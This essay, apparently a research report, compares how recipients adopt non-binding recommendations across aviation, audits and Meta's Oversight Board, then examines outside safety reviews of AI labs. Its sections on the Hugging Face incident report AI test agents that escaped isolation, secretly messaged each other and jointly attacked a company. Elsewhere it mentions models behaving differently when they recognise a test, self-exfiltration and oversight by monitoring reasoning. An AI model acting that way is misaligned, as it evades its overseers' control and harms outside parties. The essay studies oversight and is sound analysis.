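| Experience and knowledge | 21 | 16 | 57% |
| All recommendations with a verdict | 135 | 43 | 76% |

The table includes open recommendations where the NTSB approves of the recipient's plan, and one recommendation can appear under several subjects. Counting only closed recommendations gives a similar gap, with 84% for equipment and 62% for training. The gap may exist because manufacturers, which mostly received recommendations about equipment, are more willing to act than the FAA, which received 70% of all the recommendations. The numbers are also small, and Roggow did not test whether chance could explain the differences.

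Whether a recipient follows a recommendation can depend as much on who pays for it as on how much it costs. When the Oversight Board asked Meta to study how well it protected Indigenous art and similar posts, Meta would have paid for the study and a small group of users would have benefited. Shiffman and colleagues concluded that Meta declined because the work would have taken staff away from what it considered higher priorities. In their view, a company moderating posts at Meta's scale tends to neglect communities that are too small or unprofitable a share of its users.

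Meta has verifiably carried out more of the Board's recommendations about its written rules than about enforcement. Cost may explain this gap too, but part of it arises because outsiders can read a new rule but usually need Meta's internal data to confirm a change in enforcement. For example, when the Board asked Meta to restore human review of appeals to its pre-pandemic level, it could confirm the change only by knowing what share of eligible posts a person had reviewed, a figure that only Meta has.

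Meta's public enforcement reports don't solve this, because they give totals for whole policies and the Board's requests concern small parts of them. Even if a total changed, the Board would have to rule out every other cause before crediting its recommendation. Old data may also be gone. Meta couldn't say how many breast cancer posts its improved software had saved from removal over two years, because its data retention policies didn't allow it to add them up.

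### Clear wording

Advisers tend to word difficult requests more softly, so soft wording and low adoption would be correlated even if wording had no effect. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) studies a case where this was less of a problem. The Paris Principles are a non-binding UN standard for national human rights institutions. Governments had little chance to weaken the provisions they disliked, because a handful of practitioners drafted the principles in a couple of days in 1991 and governments adopted them two years later without watering them down.

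The researchers examined 22 provisions in more than 100 institutions. In their summary on Good Authority, a political science site, they report that a firm recommendation, with words such as "shall", raised the probability of adoption from 55% to 74%. A weak one, with words such as "may", left it unchanged or lowered it. The principles did not treat the power to hear individual complaints as essential, and a Chilean minister cited them to justify setting up an institution without it.

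This is the best available evidence that wording matters, but it concerns firmness more than clarity. The drafters might also have used "may" for powers that they, like many governments, thought less important.

Roggow also studied language, but his results offer little guidance on how to word a recommendation. He used software to rate the tone of the letters between the NTSB and its recipients, and corrected the ratings by hand. Where the NTSB found the response unacceptable, the letters contained about twice as much very negative language, but the refusal probably caused the harsh words rather than the other way around. Tone barely changed with the number of letters or the time a recommendation took to close. Letters to and from associations were the most positive. Letters to and from government agencies other than the FAA were about neutral, but these agencies had received only five recommendations.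 Roggow suggests that the NTSB could learn from the phrasing of successful letters, which is plausible but untested.

The Oversight Board changed how it drafts recommendations after misunderstandings like the one over the pandemic report. Shiffman and colleagues blame that one on the Board and Meta communicating only in writing, and on a recommendation that contained several requests and didn't say what would count as success. The Board now asks for one change at a time, says what would count as completing it, and talks to Meta afterwards. Fewer replies have missed the point since, but better drafting may not explain all of the improvement, because Meta was also getting more practice at replying and there was no comparison group.

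A clear test for whether a recommendation has been implemented doesn't guarantee that the recipient will apply it. For example, Meta marked the recommendation about its new research tool complete without mentioning the survey that the Board had specified as the test.

A recommendation can also lead to a large change without a test of whether it has been followed. In 2021 Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The Board asked Meta to tell people when it had removed a post over a single word or phrase, so that they could repost it without the insult. Meta thought that singling out words might mislead users, so it chose instead to warn people about the whole post before acting against it. Over 12 weeks in 2023, it sent warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content, and users deleted their posts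 more than 20% of the time. This might have counted as a failure under a strict test based on the recommendation's original wording.

### Agreement with the aim

People are more likely to follow advice they think is right. According to Keulen, the best predictor of an audit's impact is agreement among the auditors, the organisation's staff, its senior managers and its political leaders. The Dutch officials surveyed rated the impact of audits at 4.48 out of 7 on average, somewhat higher than the 3.2 in a similar Belgian survey.

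Officials can value an audit without acting on it. *The Attribution Problem in Performance Measurement in the Public Sector* (Taro, 2016) reports a survey of Estonian officials whose organisations had been audited between 2005 and 2012. Of the respondents, 40% found the audits useful, but only 21% agreed that the audits had led to changes. In Norway, but not in Estonia, existing plans for change helped to predict whether audited bodies acted.

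*Supreme Audit Institutions in a High-impact Context* (Johnsen, Reichborn-Kjennerud and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger survey of officials in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Of the 1,202 officials approached, 643 replied, but only 167 answered every question used in the analysis. The study tested 13 hypotheses and found support for four. Officials who thought the audit report was of high quality were more likely to say that their organisation had made changes. Good communication during the audit did not predict change, which casts some doubt on the common advice that auditors should build a good relationship with the people they audit.

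In these surveys, the same officials rated both the audit and its effects, so someone who liked an audit may remember it as more influential than it was. The Nordic model explained only a small part of the variation in whether organisations changed.

A study of American cities is more convincing because it recorded what the cities went on to do. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 67 city departments had run with a behavioural science group between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a small change, such as a simpler letter, meant to get more people to respond. The departments presumably cared about the aim, since they had agreed to run the trials, but by 2021 they had adopted only 27% of the changes they tested.

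The strength of the evidence made little difference. Departments adopted 30% of the ideas that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had made no difference or made things worse. What mattered was whether the city already sent a letter or email of that kind:

| What the trial tested | Adopted | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to an existing communication | 14 | 21 | 67% |
| A new communication | 6 | 52 | 12% |

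DellaVigna, Kim and Linos think the main reason for the gap is inertia. If a city improves a letter it sends every year, the new version goes out the next year without a new decision, whereas somebody has to remember a new letter and find time for it. Cities that still employed the main staff member from the trial adopted 33% of the ideas, compared with 19% elsewhere, which fits this explanation but could be due to chance. Printing and postage costs don't seem to explain the gap, because their earlier paper with the same title (2022) found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send.

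The cities didn't randomly choose which trials would use existing letters, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Revising a letter is also a much smaller change than installing a new aircraft system. Still, this is good evidence that a willing recipient may not follow through, and that an adviser can make adoption more likely by attaching a request to something the recipient already does.

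### Public attention after a disaster

A disaster makes it harder to defend doing nothing, and it can attract the attention of people with the power to act. The Reagan National collision led Congress to work on a requirement that the NTSB had wanted since 2008. Urgent recommendations can also get quick results. In 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that use harnesses people can't release quickly, and Roggow notes that the FAA did so three days later. But the FAA could issue that ban itself, without waiting for new equipment.

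Attention doesn't always lead to adoption. After the Colgan Air crash, for instance, the FAA failed to satisfy the NTSB on nearly half of the new recommendations.

Research on audits suggests that publicity contributes more to accountability than to change. Johnsen and colleagues found that where media coverage had serious consequences, such as political pressure or reputational damage, officials were more likely to say that the audit had been used to hold ministers or agencies to account. The amount of media interest did not predict whether the organisation changed. Earlier studies found that media pressure made a difference in Norway and Estonia, but not in Canada.

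Keulen reports that media attention led to changes inside organisations in only about half of the cases researchers had studied. Some of those changes may not have been improvements. Dutch organisations sometimes tightened their procedures after bad publicity, possibly just to look decisive.

### When the recipient pays the adviser

On 28 May 2026 an Oversight Board co-chair announced that Meta, which funds the Board, had committed enough extra money to keep it running through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Reuters put the amount at $13 million. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years (Rooprai, 2026, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*).

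The extension was less generous than it sounds. Meta had cut the Board's funding earlier in 2026 and reportedly planned more cuts for 2027 and 2028, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, as summarised in TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). The new money does not necessarily change any plan to end support after 2028. Quartz (2026) also described the Board's future as uncertain.

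This gives the Board a reason to avoid upsetting Meta. Its members might do so without consciously deciding to, for example by dropping a demanding recommendation because it seemed unrealistic. In the same announcement, Carozza said that Meta had renewed its commitment to answer recommendations publicly, so the Board also depends on Meta's goodwill for replies.

There are decent arguments that the Board remains independent of Meta. The trust that holds the Board's money is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has already paid in. The Board publicly criticised Meta in April 2025 for changing its content rules "hastily", and later complained that the company had withheld data. Meta's broad adoption rate fell slightly between December 2023 and August 2025, which we wouldn't expect if the Board had started asking only for what Meta wanted to give. Meta would also gain little credibility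 from a Board that never criticised it.

An adviser can make unwelcome requests of the people who fund it, as GAO regularly does when it sends Congress suggestions that Congress doesn't adopt. But GAO's place in government is secure, while the Board may have no funding after 2028.

The Board hasn't stopped criticizing publicly, but this doesn't show whether it has softened other recommendations. The April 2025 criticism also came before the reported cuts, when the 2024 commitment still had about two years left. A better test would be to have outside experts rate how demanding the Board's recommendations were, without knowing their dates, and then compare the ratings from before and after the cuts. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to treat the funding as a real risk to the Board's independence, but not as proof that its advice has changed.

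### How far the evidence separates the causes

Comparing advisory bodies can't show which cause matters most. Agencies adopt GAO's recommendations more often than Meta adopts the Oversight Board's, but agencies also have a legal duty to reply, Congress controls their budgets, and GAO can demand their records. Any of these could explain the difference. Seven causes, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and far fewer bodies than that publish usable figures.

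The causes may also interact. Suppose a recipient acts if it agrees with a recommendation or if parliament presses it, and it agrees with 80% of recommendations. Parliamentary pressure can then raise the adoption rate by at most 20 percentage points, so its average effect looks small, even though it decides the outcome for every recommendation the recipient disagrees with. Put points out that audit research has hardly examined such combinations or whether any one factor is necessary, and suggests looking for the sets of conditions that successful cases share.

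The most useful studies compare recommendations that differ mainly in the factor being studied, as the studies of the Paris Principles and the city trials roughly do. The evidence on tracking comes mainly from surveys and individual cases, which can't show what would have happened without tracking.

An adviser with many minor recommendations could learn much more with little effort. It could follow up on a random half every month and on the rest once a year, then compare how many in each group the recipients carried out. It could test in the same way whether recipients carry out more recommendations when each one states how completion will be measured. Neither test would keep safety advice from the people who need it, because the adviser would still issue every recommendation.

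## What AI labs have done with outside safety recommendations

Of the documented outside reviews of AI labs, only one seems to have enough public detail to calculate an adoption rate. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent OpenAI 17 recommendations on how it was checking a new model for dangerous abilities. By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented 8 of them (47%). That is a decent record, but OpenAI had decided beforehand what kinds of request it would consider.

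### The review of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and retrain, along with a smaller version. OpenAI can't recall such a model or add safeguards after release, so its researchers first tested what an attacker could do with it. They retrained a copy to stop refusing harmful requests and to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They wanted to know whether it would reach "High", one of the danger levels in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

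Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI therefore asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to look for weaknesses in its method. It gave them an early draft of its paper on the experiments, details of the training data and records of a trial run on an older model. It also answered questions for an hour.

METR described the outcome that October. It had marked six of its recommendations as highly urgent, and several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model corrects mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test could decide whether OpenAI rated the model High.

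| METR's urgent request | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed faults that had inflated the scores and retested all the models | Implemented |
| Retrain the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Show how scores rise with more computing during the test | Published a plot for one test | Implemented |
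| State what money, skill and data the attacker would have | Defined the attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Explained why it uses ProtocolQA, but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

METR had asked for plots on both biology and hacking. OpenAI's paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), also shows how scores on hacking challenges rise with the number of attempts, which helps justify the third verdict. It estimates that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

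The last request probably mattered most to outsiders, because without the criteria nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a model it rates below High belongs there. OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. There is a reasonable case for some judgement, because a fixed threshold can become outdated when a company adds a new test. As a compromise, METR suggested that OpenAI update its thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of testing.

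OpenAI was less responsive to the other 11 recommendations, of which it implemented 3. It also preferred improving its existing experiments to running new ones. It implemented 5 of METR's 7 recommendations for drawing out the model's full abilities, but only 2 of 6 for additional tests. This resembles the American city trials, where departments were much more willing to change an existing letter than to start sending a new one. The numbers are small, though, and OpenAI had little time for new tests before the release.

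### Counting all three reviewers

According to METR, OpenAI counted 9 of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counted 8. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical description published with the models, lists it as implemented, but METR considered it only partly addressed.

The model card covers all three reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. (The appendix describes only ten adopted items, perhaps because it merges two of them.)

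These totals seem inconsistent with METR's. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the 22 leaves 5 for SecureBio and Kang, but subtracting METR's 6 urgent ones from the 12 leaves 6 urgent ones. All the published totals would fit if another reviewer also made one of METR's less urgent recommendations and marked it urgent, and OpenAI counted the two as one. In that case, SecureBio and Kang made six recommendations between them, all urgent, of which OpenAI adopted three and refused three. This is a guess, because the model card doesn't attribute recommendations to individual reviewers.

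OpenAI gave reasons for refusing three urgent recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little gain from repeating all the tests. The paper gives this some support for hacking, where letting the model choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same safety signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
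- A reviewer wanted a comparison of how open and closed models refuse requests. OpenAI said that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in tasks it uses for testing, so the comparison would reveal little about truly harmful ones.

These are respectable reasons. The second refusal also shows that a recipient sometimes can't adopt every recommendation, since dropping ProtocolQA would have made much of METR's advice on improving it pointless.

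But OpenAI refused or did not carry out 11 recommendations in all, and it explained only these three in the model card. METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for the recommendations the company did not adopt, so the reviewers may have heard more than the public did. The US Secretary of Transportation, by contrast, must publish reasons for refusing any NTSB recommendation.

### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the testing, and was feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the rules had also allowed recommendations about safeguards, and METR made a low-priority one that OpenAI did not implement. The merits of releasing the model were out of scope. A recommendation like the NTSB's request for new cockpit recorders could not have met these conditions, so the 47% rate covers only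 quick improvements to one set of experiments.

The deadline did help, because OpenAI could act on the advice before the release. OpenAI might have answered a more ambitious request by promising to look into it for the next model.

METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this review did not change its conclusions but did require it to remove one passage. That passage, in its discussion of the request for clear criteria, mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential. Comparing a draft with the final version is one of the few ways to find out whether a recommendation changed anything. Without that comparison, readers can confirm that the published paper contains what METR asked for, but not how much of it was already in the draft.

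These conditions seem to be normal for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors must submit anything they want to publish for written approval, and the contract terms are confidential unless OpenAI discloses them. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

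### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in published reports that the models pose very little risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed two of these reports and part of a third between October 2025 and May 2026. Its task was broader than in the gpt-oss review because it judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions.

In the first review, METR recommended that Anthropic track incidents, run additional tests and filter its training data, among other things. Anthropic had shown METR drafts with and without redactions, and it supplied more evidence when METR followed up. Both the report and the review went through several revisions before publication. Some of Anthropic's revisions were probably responses to METR, but readers can't tell which from the finished report.

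The second review left a better record because METR published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR advised readers to rely on the first review, which assessed the report as METR originally received it, and added an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. The criticism therefore stays on record even if a company corrects its report in response. In the gpt-oss case, OpenAI's confidentiality rules prevented METR from making even a limited comparison of this kind.

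In March, METR recommended, among other things, a closer study of whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the 3 March version, though not necessarily its wording.

The third review, in May, was the most critical. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and a different framing of the questions, and asked Anthropic to also report other kinds of evidence. METR again published two reviews and expected a corrected public report.

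Outsiders can check whether the public report still miscounts the missing answer and whether the next survey has a larger sample. But it is much harder for them to tell whether Anthropic now tracks incidents properly or filters its training data differently. The changes METR expected in March and May were also changes to a document. A company can correct its argument that a model is safe without making the model any safer, although a more accurate argument should help its managers make better decisions.

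The summaries of the three reviews group the recommendations by subject. They don't give the number of recommendations or Anthropic's progress on earlier ones, so an adoption rate can't be calculated from them. Test recognition came up in October and again in March. Anthropic may have neglected the October criticism, or the problem may have arisen again in the newer model.

All three times, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so these reviews can't show what Anthropic would do if METR thought a model too dangerous. In May, METR agreed because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests of the model. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks before METR finished the March review, so neither of the last two reviews could have influenced the decision to release it.

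### METR's exercise with four companies

In early 2026 METR tried assessing several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI agents in their own work. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the gpt-oss terms. They received a draft a week before publication for information only, though METR made small edits in response to their comments. But the companies kept a good deal of control in other ways:

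| Subject | What the companies could do | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Withdraw at any point before approving the use of their non-public information | Nothing, because a company could leave silently |
| Non-public information | Remove it or make it anonymous | That something was missing, if METR thought it highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Private reports | Receive METR's findings about their own company | Only what METR included in the public report |

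Four companies took part, but that number is harder to interpret because participants had the right to leave silently. If a fifth company had withdrawn after seeing an embarrassing result, the public report could have looked the same. The rule could matter even if no company withdrew, since METR also had reason to avoid provoking a withdrawal.

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the rules and its smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not defend solidly and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings, and it probably would have got much less information on stricter terms. But the public can't use the exercise to see which company takes advice best. The public also wouldn't see any recommendations in the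 private reports unless METR or the company disclosed them.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, come to its premises to investigate the accident. Platformer noted that this was voluntary.

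METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the terms OpenAI set for the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, and it excluded its own investigation process and its plans for fixing the problem. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the work.

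The NTSB's investigation of the Reagan National collision led to 50 recommendations, which anyone can now track. The METR investigators had to explain what the agents did, but their job did not include assessing OpenAI's remedies, so their report gives the public little to track.

OpenAI responded quickly when the investigators asked for better data. They were originally due to visit for two days, but after they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together its datasets, the company invited them back for two more. When their second report pointed out gaps, it invited them again and gave them a fuller set of records. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that their understanding of the attack changed greatly during that last visit. This is good evidence that outside criticism can change what a lab discloses, though not that it changes how the lab works.

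OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes many changes to the company's practices. For example, OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI presents the new safeguards as a response to the incident and to the abilities of a forthcoming model.

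Some of these changes may have begun as outside advice. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped identify improvements, and that the METR and Redwood assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. But OpenAI does not link particular changes to particular recommendations, and a list of changes can't show which advice a company rejected.

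Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose the investigators, decided what they could see, and will decide what to do about the findings. They also point out that the investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. The objection is fair, although OpenAI could have shown outsiders nothing. METR writes that it knew its investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

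METR has since asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved. METR made a similar request about tracking incidents to Anthropic in October 2025, but this time it addressed the whole industry, so no particular company is responsible for answering.

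### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside reviewers depend on a lab's staff to explain documents and supply data. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether staff can do this safely.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI faulted how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

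OpenAI denies this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had done.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator, and Korbak's account covers only what OpenAI told him. But OpenAI had invited METR in, so some OpenAI staff must have had permission to share sensitive information. It would help to know what Korbak sent, whether OpenAI had approved it and what METR thought it was entitled to receive.

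The dismissals could affect outside advice even if OpenAI acted properly. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about their departure had discouraged open disagreement within the company. An employee who is unsure what they are allowed to say may answer METR's questions more cautiously, and METR might then miss a problem it would otherwise have raised. There is no evidence yet that this has happened. In the same letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company, which suggests they did not assume it would.

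### Government institutes and internal advisers

OpenAI also works with two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. OpenAI's November 2025 account of external testing mentions both but lists no recommendations from either. Neither body seems to publish a tally of what it has asked labs to change and how the labs responded.

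Labs' internal advisers are at least as hard to assess. METR's gpt-oss recommendations went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as well as to the researchers running the experiments. The group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model stayed below High. OpenAI published that conclusion, but the model card lists no changes the group asked for. OpenAI also has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and a network of physicians who advise it on mental health, but describes their role only in general terms.

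In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The new arrangement may work as well or better, but reorganisations make it easier to lose track of old advice, such as METR's request for clear risk criteria, which OpenAI has not fully met. Staff departures also make this easier, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cites a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI during the year.

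### How few cases permit a rate

To calculate an adoption rate, one needs a count of the recommendations and a record of what happened to them. Few of the published cases provide either:

| Case | Public count of recommendations | Public record of what the lab did | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss | 17 | METR's check against the published paper | 47% |
| All three reviewers on gpt-oss | 22 | OpenAI's own account | 50% |
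| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | None in the summaries | Revisions to the reports | None |
| METR's four-company exercise | None | None | None |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | None | OpenAI's list of changes, not matched to advice | None |

The first two rows overlap, so there is only one case, and it involves one model, one company and a few weeks of work. OpenAI had screened the subjects in advance, so METR's 17 recommendations were not a random sample of everything outsiders might ask of labs. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the adoption rate would run from about 26% to 69%, so the real uncertainty is wider.

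OpenAI's 47% adoption rate for METR's recommendations (8 of 17) counts only verified, full implementation. On the same basis, Meta adopted 19% of the Oversight Board's recommendations, and the Defense Department adopted 41% of GAO's. The comparison between OpenAI and Meta is imperfect because the Oversight Board can ask for changes that take years. If METR had been free to add ten harder requests and OpenAI had adopted one of them, OpenAI's rate would have fallen to 33% (9 of 27).

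A second adoption rate may soon be available. METR published its first set of recommendations to Anthropic in October 2025, long enough ago for a first look at what the company has done. METR or Anthropic would only need to publish a numbered list of the recommendations, with the status of each and whether anyone outside Anthropic had checked it.

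## Whether advisory oversight would work for AI labs

There is only one measured case of a lab following outside advice, so anyone who wants to rely on advisory oversight of AI has to argue mostly from other fields. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advisory bodies elsewhere see most of their advice adopted.
2. AI labs resemble the recipients of that advice in the ways that affect adoption.
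3. So AI labs would adopt most of the advice they received.
4. So advisory oversight would change most of what needs changing at AI labs.

Some recipients of non-binding recommendations adopt most of them, but AI labs look more like the recipients that adopt fewer. Even if a lab adopted most of the recommendations it received, most of the danger could remain.

### How well the analogy holds

Federal agencies carry out 77% of GAO's recommendations within five years. Meta has verifiably carried out only 34% of the Oversight Board's, even counting partial changes, and the Thirlwall Inquiry's lawyers could count at most 22% of the recommendations from British healthcare inquiries as carried out. So the claim that most advice is adopted fits permanent public auditors better than advisory bodies in general.

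An AI lab is more like Meta than like a federal agency, and Meta was itself one of the four companies that METR assessed in early 2026. Labs are private companies, they choose which outsiders to let in, and no legislature sets their budgets. They can change their practices without federal rulemaking, which ought to help, but Meta hasn't adopted recommendations at a higher rate than the FAA. Many lab managers say openly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so labs may share a safety adviser's aims more often than Meta shares the Board's. Shared aims probably help only a little, since American cities adopted just 27% of the ideas they had themselves agreed to test.

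Getting from adopted advice to solved problems takes a further premise. Suppose reviewers can see a share *s* of the changes a lab needs to make, they ask for a share *q* of those, and the lab adopts a share *r* of what they ask for. The lab then makes this share of the needed changes:

s × q × r

If *r* is the NTSB's 82% and the other two are 70% each, the result is 40%. If *r* is the 47% from the gpt-oss review, the result cannot exceed 47%, however much access the adviser has or however bold it is. Even that figure would overstate the adviser's effect, because it includes changes that the lab would have made anyway.

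### The missing regulator

The FAA can turn an NTSB recommendation into a rule, and Congress can do so when the FAA won't. Outside reviewers of AI labs have weaker government backing. The Trump administration vets advanced models before release, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep its vetting framework secret. Reviewers therefore can't tell whether a lab's decision to ignore their recommendations would count against its model.

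In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the White House. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted, while the text was still unpublished, that the accord raised questions about enforcement. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls a month later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

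This kind of pressure may still work, because a company that fears a harsher law has a reason to look cooperative. But when recovery money depended on following advice, European governments adopted barely more of it in difficult areas, perhaps because they didn't expect to lose the money. A lab that doesn't expect the White House to act on an auditor's report is in a similar position. The objection is mostly right, although it is a reason not to rely on advice alone rather than a reason to have no advisers.

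### Five years, or twenty-one models

GAO's latest five-year rate covers recommendations from fiscal year 2020, before Anthropic existed. The release dates of Anthropic's Opus models show how badly such a window fits a lab:

| Model | Released | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
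| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |

The average gap between releases is 86 days. At that pace, Anthropic would release about 21 more models before anyone could calculate a five-year adoption rate for advice on Opus 4.

Much good advice still applies after the model that prompted it has been replaced. A request to rerun one model's biology tests is pointless within months, but a request to track incidents, or to publish the criteria for rating a model dangerous, applies to every later model too. A few weeks is a fair window for judging whether a lab has acted on advice about a single model, and OpenAI acted on half of its reviewers' recommendations about gpt-oss before release. For lasting practices, it might be better to report how many more models a lab released before it made the change than how many years it took.

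Frequent releases may even help. If a lab tests a model every three months, its adviser can attach requests to that routine, much as recommendations to American cities could be added to letters the cities already sent.

### The one measure a lab refuses

A lab could accept nineteen requests for better tests but refuse a request to delay a release. How much the better tests improve safety would then depend on how the safeguards work together.

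If an attacker has to get past three independent safeguards that each fail 20% of the time, all three fail together 0.8% of the time. Improving one so that it fails only 10% of the time halves the risk to 0.4%, even if the lab refuses to change the other two. If there are instead three separate routes to the same harm, each open 20% of the time, at least one is open 48.8% of the time. Permanently closing one only lowers this to 36%.

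The danger from misaligned models looks closer to the second case. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight routes to harm, including hidden flaws in code, corrupted training data for later models, and a model copying itself out of the company. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that dealing with eight routes a company has thought of is weak evidence about the routes it hasn't thought of. If that is right, advisers should prefer measures that cover many routes at once, such as monitoring, and it would matter a great deal if a lab refused one of these measures.

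Nobody knows how a lab would respond to a request to hold back a model, because neither METR's reviews of Anthropic nor the gpt-oss review tested this.

### Rivalry and secrecy

A three-month delay would mean about one fewer release for Anthropic at its 2025 pace, while its competitors carried on. An FAA rule binds every airline it covers, so complying puts none of them at a disadvantage, but an adviser to one lab can't make the others wait. A common standard would ease this problem. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Competition matters much less when an adviser asks for an extra test or a clearer report.

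Secrecy affects all kinds of advice. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). For example, Anthropic uses the strongest model described in its August report only internally. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that report but, as thezvi pointed out, had not.

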